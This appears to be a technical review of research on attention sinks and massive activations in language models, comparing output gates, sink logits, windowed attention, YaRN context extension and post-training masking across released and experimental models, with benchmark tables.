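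RULER is a benchmark of artificial tasks that a program can generate at any length. *Efficient Long-Context Modeling in Diffusion Language Models via Block Approximate Sparse Attention* (2026) groups the tasks into four types: retrieving hidden facts, finding frequent words, answering questions and tracing chains of variables. The official version hides some facts in essays by Paul Graham, as *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) notes, and surrounds the passages needed to answer questions with irrelevant paragraphs.

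### The gated model after extension

Qiu, Wang and colleagues started with a standard model and a gated one, each trained on 3.5 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096. They raised the rotary base from 10,000 to one million and trained both models on another 80 billion tokens in sequences of about 32,000. They then used YaRN to extend the context to about 128,000 tokens. They don't give the models' size for this experiment, but the only benchmark scores they list after 3.5 trillion tokens are for the pair with 1.7 billion parameters.

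| Text length | Standard, before YaRN | Gated, before YaRN | Standard, after YaRN | Gated, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 8k | 85.88 | 87.11 | 71.52 | 80.01 |
| 16k | 83.15 | 84.61 | 61.23 | 76.74 |
| 32k | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64k | – | – | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128k | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before context extension with YaRN, the gated model led by less than two points at every length, and by only 0.27 at 32k. Sinks therefore don't seem to hurt long-context performance much within the length a model was trained on. After extension, the gated model led by 35 points at 32k and 27 at 128k.

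Most of the standard model's decline occurs at lengths it could already handle. At 32k, YaRN cut its score from 79.50 to 37.94, and the score fell only another six points between 32k and 128k. The gated model lost 7 points at 32k and another 14 by 128k. This suggests that the gate mainly helps the model tolerate the change to its position encoding, and helps less with processing longer texts. An engineer could avoid the loss at 32k by using YaRN only for longer texts. The gated model's practical advantage would then be the 27 to 29 points at 64k and 128k.

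Qiu, Wang and colleagues hypothesize that a standard model uses sinks to regulate how much each head contributes, and that these sinks depend on scores that the new rotation changes. In their account, a gated model instead regulates its heads with gate values, which it computes from the hidden state without any rotation.

In the earlier example with three irrelevant tokens, if a change in rotation lowers the sink's score from 5 to 3, the irrelevant tokens get 13% of the attention instead of 2%, and the head adds about six times as much noise to the residual stream. YaRN's larger scores have the opposite effect because they widen the gap between the sink and the other tokens. Measuring first-token attention in the standard model before and after YaRN would show which effect is stronger.

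The gate isn't fully protected either, because in later layers the hidden state already contains the outputs of earlier attention blocks. Gated heads also still use rotated queries and keys to find relevant tokens. Qiu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously explain how sinks affect a model's ability to handle longer texts. A model with a value gate would be a useful control, because the gate improves predictions but leaves much of the sink in place. If that model also tolerated YaRN well, the absence of a sink would be a less likely explanation.

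The result comes from one pair of models, one extension method and one benchmark. The gap is too large to be ordinary variation in benchmark scores, but another extension procedure could give a different result. In the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), for example, Arcee's smallest model, Trinity Nano, scored 0.38 on a RULER retrieval task at 128k after training on texts of that length, and 0.548 after training on texts twice as long. Better data and training settings raised the score to 0.864. Further training after YaRN might similarly let the standard model recover much of its loss.

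All 12 RULER scores that Shen and Shen (2026) report for standard and gated attention in *Gated Sparse Attention* match those of Qiu, Wang and colleagues after rounding. Shen and Shen report training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens from a different dataset, but separate training runs would almost certainly not produce such a match. Their scores therefore don't count as an independent replication of the gate's advantage.

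### Sink logits and gates in windowed models

Many recent models limit most of their layers to a window of nearby tokens, which reduces the computation needed for long texts. Once the first token has left the window, a head in such a layer can no longer use it as a sink. A sink logit is still available at every position, and in a windowed layer its effect doesn't weaken as the text grows.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes Xiaomi's test of this combination in a 32-billion-parameter model. Xiaomi trained the model on 250 billion tokens in texts of 8,192 tokens, then on 40 billion tokens in texts of 32,768 tokens. The long-context tests covered mathematics problems (GSM-Infinite), retrieval where the question and answer share few words (NoLiMa), RULER, and finding one of several similar requests in a conversation (MRCR).

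| Attention | GSM-Infinite | NoLiMa | RULER at 32k | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 12.3 | 49.7 | 89.4 | 32.5 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, with sink logits | 17.3 | 51.2 | 89.4 | 34.4 |
| Mostly 512-token windows, with sink logits | 17.2 | 38.5 | 84.7 | 19.6 |

The model with 128-token windows and sink logits matched or beat full attention on all four tests. Xiaomi also trained a version without sink logits, but gives only general benchmark scores for it. That version scored 54.9% on MMLU, a test of academic questions, compared with 58.3% with sink logits and 57.3% with full attention. Sink logits therefore helped windowed attention on short texts, but how much they helped on long texts can't be determined from these scores. Window size had a large effect by itself. With sink logits in both models, widening the window from 128 to 512 tokens lowered the MRCR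 score from 34.4 to 19.6.

The final MiMo-V2-Flash model, which has 309 billion parameters and uses sink logits, retrieved hidden facts with nearly 100% success at context lengths from 32k to 256k tokens. A model with sink logits can therefore work well on long texts, at least for simple retrieval, but there is no version of this size without them for comparison.

StepFun compared gates with sink tokens more directly for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). In a model with 100 billion parameters, with 10 billion active per token, a per-head gate gave an average benchmark score of 64.43 and sink tokens gave 62.46. Both versions had the same mix of windowed and full attention, with a window of 512 tokens. The average measures overall quality, so it doesn't show which design works better on long texts.

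### Sinks and short-range prediction

The length of the training texts also affects whether sinks form. Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied which positions count towards the training loss in several runs, including the one described in the first section, which had no loss on the early positions. If the loss covers positions 1,024 to 4,096, the model can still attend to the first 1,023 tokens, but it isn't trained to predict the next token at those positions.

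| Positions in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1–1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1–4,096 (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024–5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048–4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048–6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Extending the loss from 256 to 4,096 positions hardly changed the sink ratio. Leaving the early positions out of the loss reduced the ratio sharply, even when the loss covered about as many positions as in the standard model (the rows ending at 5,120 and 6,144). The drop therefore doesn't come from computing the loss on fewer positions.

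Sun, Canziani and colleagues think sinks support short-range prediction, partly because heads with sinks mostly attend to tokens near the query. They argue that these heads can easily reduce the influence of distant text by attending to the first token. A sink reduces attention to near and distant tokens by the same proportion, so it can't make a head favor nearby ones. But it can keep the head's output small unless a nearby token's attention score is high enough to rival the sink's.

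This explanation doesn't say why heads at late positions wouldn't also need a no-op. Averaging may be part of the reason. If a head spreads its attention over $n$ unrelated tokens, the random part of its output shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. Considerable noise remains over three tokens, but over 1,024 tokens it is 32 times smaller than for a single token, and the output is close to a constant that later layers can learn to ignore. Heads would then need sinks most in short contexts, though nobody has tested this directly.

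The measurement may also exaggerate the drop. Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed every sink ratio on 64-token texts, but the loss for the last four models excluded the first 64 positions. These models could have sinks at position 3,000, which can't be detected in such short texts. Measuring attention from late positions in 4,096-token texts would show whether they do.

Massive activations persisted in the four models with few sinks. Peak activation rose at least eightfold in three of them, and the model with the fewest sinks still had a peak of 7,193. A low sink ratio is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will work in low precision.

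### A small test of gates and attention residuals

In September 2026, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin asked in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* whether the benefits of gating last at much greater lengths. They have so far published only a pilot, in which they trained models of about one million parameters on sequences of 96 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 768.

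The pilot compared four designs with eight layers each:

- **Softmax:** standard attention with rotary position encoding.
- **Softmax with a gate:** the same model with an elementwise output gate.
- **Hybrid:** six linear-attention layers and two gated softmax layers, without position encoding. This imitates the layout of Kimi K3, a model that advertises a context of one million tokens.
- **Hybrid with attention residuals:** the same model with a different way of combining layer outputs.

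Attention residuals replace the running sum of the residual stream with a weighted average. Layer $\ell$ receives

$$h_\ell = \sum_i \alpha_i^\ell\, b_i$$

where $b_0$ is the token embedding and each later $b_i$ is the sum of the layer outputs in one block, here a group of four layers. The weights $\alpha_i^\ell$ come from a softmax and sum to 1, so no entry of $h_\ell$ can be larger than the largest entry among the $b_i$. Large values can still build up within a block.

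Each test sequence contained a key and its value, three distractor pairs, and a final question about the first key. Guessing among all 12 possible values gives 8.3% accuracy, and guessing among the four in the sequence gives 25%. The table shows means over three seeds, and the peak is the average of the layer maxima.

| Design | First-token attention, 96 tokens | First-token attention, 768 tokens | Peak activation, 96 tokens | Recall, 96 tokens | Recall, 768 tokens |
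|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 31.6% | 12.6% | 74.9 | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| Softmax with gate | 26.1% | 10.3% | 36.2 | 28.1% | 31.8% |
| Hybrid | 18.3% | 7.5% | 97.9 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Hybrid with attention residuals | 20.2% | 4.6% | 38.9 | 5.7% | 7.0% |

The pilot results are inconclusive about the gate's effect on the sink. First-token attention in the three standard models was 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%, a spread far larger than the 5.5-point difference between the two designs. The gate also never learned to close, averaging 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the 15-billion-parameter model that lost its sink. The pilot models trained for only 1,500 steps, about 2.3 million tokens, so they provide little evidence about gates in larger models.

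The gate halved the peak activation, and attention residuals cut it by 60% without reducing first-token attention at the training length. Rizwan and colleagues point out that part of the 60% reduction follows from the averaging itself. All the peaks are below 100, so the pilot doesn't show how either change affects true massive activations.

As sequences get longer, the standard model's attention sink grows relative to an even share of attention, even though first-token attention falls. Rizwan and colleagues use $1/T$ as the even share for $T$ tokens and find that the sink grows from about 30 to 97 times that share. But $1/T$ is the even share only at the last position. Averaged over positions, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token 4.4% at 96 tokens and 0.8% at 768. By this measure, the sink still grows, but only from about 7 to 16 times the even share.

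Recall also varied with the position of the answer. At 768 tokens, the standard model recalled 20.6% of answers placed in the first quarter of the sequence and 35.8% of those in the last quarter. The gated model recalled 35.7% and 35.9%. Rizwan and colleagues nevertheless report that the gated model favors late answers more strongly, because its recall rose from about 22% in the first tenth of the sequence to 50% in the last. Each tenth is based on 96 sequences, so those figures are uncertain by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points. Neither model scored far above 25%, which is possible without real retrieval, so the pilot can't show whether removing sinks makes a model read its context more evenly. The hybrids never learned the task, probably because their simplified linear layers lacked a step that removes outdated information from memory.

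The pilot's clearest result was that the standard model's first-token attention dropped from 31.6% to 4.9%, close to the even share of 4.4%, when only the answer counted towards the loss. All three seeds were between 4.6% and 5.1%, and recall barely changed. This agrees with Sun, Canziani and colleagues' finding that sinks depend on where a model has to make predictions. However, the peak activation fell from 74.9 to 26.2 in the pilot, whereas it rose tenfold in their 7-billion-parameter model.

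Rizwan and colleagues plan to test Kimi K3 at seven lengths up to one million tokens, using preset criteria. One condition for counting the sink as fixed is that average first-token attention in the softmax layers stays below 5% at every length. This threshold is too lenient for the longest texts. At one million tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token about 0.0014% on average, so a model could meet the threshold with more than 3,000 times that amount.

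## Released models, and changes made after pretraining

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that researchers trained for experiments. Released models are larger and were trained on far more text. Qiu, Huang and colleagues gave four of them the same texts and recorded attention and hidden states in every layer.

### Four released models

| Model | Gate or sink logit | Sink on actual tokens | Massive activations | Residual sinks |
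|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | neither | yes | yes, above 1,000 in two dimensions | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | neither | yes | yes | yes |
| Qwen3-Next | output gate | weaker | none prominent, maximum 38.5 | yes |
| gpt-oss | sink logit | no | no | yes |

One would expect this pattern from the controlled experiments. The two kinds of large value can also share a dimension. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, dimension 1423 has a massive activation on the first token and is large on most other tokens too.

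The value of 38.5 for Qwen3-Next is surprisingly low, because the same researchers trained a 24.6-billion-parameter model with a layout based on Qwen3-Next, including the gate, and its peak was 1,960. One possible reason is that 38.5 is an average over all layers, since the researchers averaged hidden states that way for their figures. In a 48-layer model, a value of about 1,800 in a single layer could produce that average. Massive activations usually persist through most layers, so such a large peak in only one layer is unlikely, but 38.5 may still understate the true peak.

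Qwen3-Next also differs from earlier Qwen models in more than its gate. According to *Alibaba's new model uses hybrid attention layers and a sparse MoE architecture*, Alibaba started from the design of Qwen3-30B-A3B and increased the number of experts from 128 to 512. It also replaced three quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that keeps a fixed-size memory of earlier text. The other quarter still use softmax attention, now with an output gate. Qwen3-Next was also trained on fewer tokens, 15 trillion compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3, according to Marie (2026) in *Qwen3.5*.

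Linear attention lowers the peak even without a gate, as the 2-billion-parameter models of Qiu, Huang and colleagues show:

| Attention layers | Peak without gate | Peak with gate |
|---|---|---|
| All softmax | 6,000 | 2,800 |
| One softmax layer for every three linear ones | 1,800 | 1,100 |
| All linear | 510 | – |

Mixing in linear layers cut the peak by 70%, while adding a gate to the all-softmax model cut it by 53%. The gate therefore can't be the only reason activations are small in Qwen3-Next. Most of the researchers also work on Alibaba's Qwen team, which developed both the gate and two of the four inspected models. The inspection supports the controlled experiments but can't replace them, because no two of the inspected models differ only in how they handle surplus attention.

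### Which later models use a gate or a sink logit

Alibaba kept the output gate in Qwen3.5, the series after Qwen3-Next. The documentation for MaxText, a code library for training language models, describes Qwen3.5's gated layer as identical to the one in Qwen3-Next, and SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5* lists output gating as enabled in the largest model's configuration. Arcee's Trinity Large and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also use output gates.

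| Model | Layers | Gated softmax layers | Linear-attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, 80 billion parameters | 48 | 12 | 36 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 93 | 24 | 69 |
| Trinity Large | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The Qwen3.5 figures come from Qwen's model cards, and the Qwen3-Next and Trinity Large figures come from Sebastian Raschka. In Trinity Large, 45 of the 60 layers attend only to a window of 4,096 tokens, and every layer has an elementwise gate. Trinity Large would be better than Qwen3-Next for checking what a gate does at this scale because it has no linear attention.

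Kimi K3 would be harder to interpret because it also replaces the ordinary residual stream with attention residuals. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* points out that Kimi K3's developers report benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. The adoption of output gates shows that developers can train very large models with them, but not that the sinks in those models are gone.

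Developers made these changes for reasons largely unrelated to attention sinks. Alibaba changed the design of Qwen3-Next to make training more efficient and stable. In its comparison for Step 3.5 Flash, StepFun favoured a per-head gate over sink tokens because the gate scored higher on benchmarks.

After OpenAI used sink logits in gpt-oss, Xiaomi adopted them for MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek adopted them for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek says it uses them so that a head's total attention doesn't have to equal 1 and can even be close to 0.

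The rest of DeepSeek-V4's design makes a sink logit especially useful. To save memory, the model compresses groups of tokens into single entries, each used as both key and value, and normalizes every entry just before attention. An ordinary sink needs a key that attracts attention and a value close to zero, but here the key and value are the same vector, and normalization keeps that vector from being close to zero. A head could still learn an output matrix that ignores the vector's direction, but a sink logit is a simpler way to output nothing.

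DeepSeek-V4's design also limits a weakness of sink logits, which have less effect as more tokens enter the softmax. In some layers, each query attends to a fixed number of compressed entries and a window of recent tokens, so the softmax denominator stops growing once the text is long enough. In the other layers, the denominator keeps growing, but more slowly, because each entry represents many tokens.

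*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which describes the architecture of DeepSeek's next model, doesn't state whether the model keeps the sink logits, but it shows how normalization can help with low precision. Each stored entry has 512 numbers after normalization, and the learned scales are at most about 1, so no number can exceed about $\sqrt{512}$, or 22.6. The largest that DeepSeek observed during training was around 10. This limited range allowed DeepSeek to simplify the main cache's 4-bit format with no measurable loss of accuracy. Even if the residual stream contains massive activations, they can't enter this cache at full size.

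### Weakening massive activations in a finished model

All of these developers made the change before training. Changing a finished model is harder, because its weights have already adapted to sinks and massive activations. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues try to weaken the effect of massive activations without removing them.

Their method, WeMask, starts at the layer where massive activations first appear, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. In the attention blocks after that point, it selects the dimensions with the largest learned scales in RMSNorm and sets them to zero for the first token:

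$$\tilde h_0 = h_0 \odot (1-m)$$

Here $h_0$ is the first token's input to the attention block, and $m$ is 1 in the selected dimensions and 0 elsewhere. WeMask changes only the input to attention, so the massive activations stay in the residual stream and still cause problems for low-precision arithmetic.

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to follow instructions and measured its average score on five benchmarks. They applied the mask either to the fine-tuned model or during fine-tuning as well:

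| Share of dimensions masked | Mask added after fine-tuning | Mask also used in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43 | – |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 30% | 64.88 | 64.73 |
| 50% | 64.74 | 64.76 |
| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

They conclude that moderately weakening the sink helps and that removing it completely hurts. Masking everything clearly lowers the scores, but moderate masking raises them by at most half a point. Each score comes from three seeds that varied only the evaluation, so they don't capture the variation between fine-tuning runs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the mask after fine-tuning slightly lowered all five scores, and the average fell from 64.2 to 63.9.

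The choice of dimensions matters. When Shi and colleagues instead masked the dimensions with the largest activations, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 49.2% on PIQA and from 86.7% to 29.1% on ARC-Challenge. Both results are close to guessing, since PIQA questions have two answer choices and ARC-Challenge questions mostly have four. Random masking also lowered accuracy substantially, to 56.0% on PIQA and 57.5% on ARC-Challenge.

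WeMask probably avoids this damage because it leaves the massive activations mostly intact. The model still worked with 70% of the dimensions masked, which suggests that its massive activations lie among the 30% with the smallest learned scales. That would fit Qiu, Huang and colleagues' finding that trained models give very small scales to the dimensions of residual sinks. If so, the method weakens the sink by masking other entries in the first token's vector rather than the dominant ones. Counting how many massive dimensions the mask covers at each setting would test this.

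### Why removing a sink afterwards is different

Sun, Canziani and colleagues interpret a sink as a gate that the model builds from the first token. On that view, the collapse at 100% happens because removing the sink from a finished model takes away its gate without replacing it. Models that work well without sinks learned another way to keep a head's output small.

In Qwen3, whose attention has no bias terms, masking every dimension turns the first token's key and value into zero vectors, so its score is always 0. This has the same effect as switching the model to softmax-1 without retraining it. In the earlier example with three irrelevant tokens, if the sink's score drops from 5 to 0, each of the four tokens gets a quarter of the attention, and the head adds (0.25, 0.75) to the residual stream, over 20 times as much as before. If the score drops only to 4.5, the irrelevant tokens together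 get 3.2% of the attention instead of 2.0%, a change too small to disrupt later layers.

The last row of the table supports this explanation. When the model could adapt to the full mask during fine-tuning, it scored 62.24, avoiding about nine tenths of the loss. It still couldn't use the first token as a sink in the masked layers. It may have learned lower scores for irrelevant tokens, or it may have moved the sink to the second token, which the mask doesn't cover. Attention maps would show which happened.

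On some tests, however, full masking did no harm. In the mathematics and safety tests, Shi and colleagues applied the mask in only one layer at inference. Accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed, from 20.3% to 20.9%, and the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, rose from 66.2 to 79.8. But accuracy on another mathematics test, MATH-500, fell from 43.0% to 38.3%. A sink can form again in the layers after the mask, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of removing it throughout the network.

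### Adding gates or biases to a finished model

Shi and colleagues also added output gates to finished models during fine-tuning. The table shows averages over five benchmarks:

| Fine-tuning | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.2 | 77.8 |
| With new output gates | 69.8 | 71.4 |
| With WeMask | 73.7 | 78.5 |

The gates lowered the average by 3.4 points in the smaller model and 6.5 in the larger one. Shi and colleagues suggest that adding gates at this stage disrupts what the model has already learned.

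The gates' initial values may explain much of this, although the paper doesn't describe their starting weights. A sigmoid gate with small starting weights begins near 0.5, so adding one to every head roughly halves each head's output. Multiplying the output by $2\sigma(XW)$ instead, with $W=0$ at the start, would set every gate to exactly 1 and leave the model's initial behavior unchanged. An ordinary sigmoid with a bias of 4 would also start almost fully open, at 0.98, but its slope there is about a fourteenth of its slope at 0.5, so the gate would learn more slowly.

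Even a well-initialized gate might not remove the sink. A pretrained model already uses the sink to shrink its heads' outputs, so replacing it would do little to lower the training loss. Similarly, Fu and colleagues found that Elastic-Softmax left the sink in place when its offset started at zero. Shi and colleagues report only benchmark scores for their gated models, so it isn't clear whether the sinks became weaker. A useful test would start the gates at 1, continue pretraining on billions of tokens, and track first-token attention throughout.

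If a model always starts with the same beginning-of-sequence token, an engineer can compute that token's keys and values once in high precision and load them into the cache, as with a learned sink token. The cached keys and values then work like fixed key and value biases. This method needs no training and leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but it doesn't help with massive activations on later tokens.
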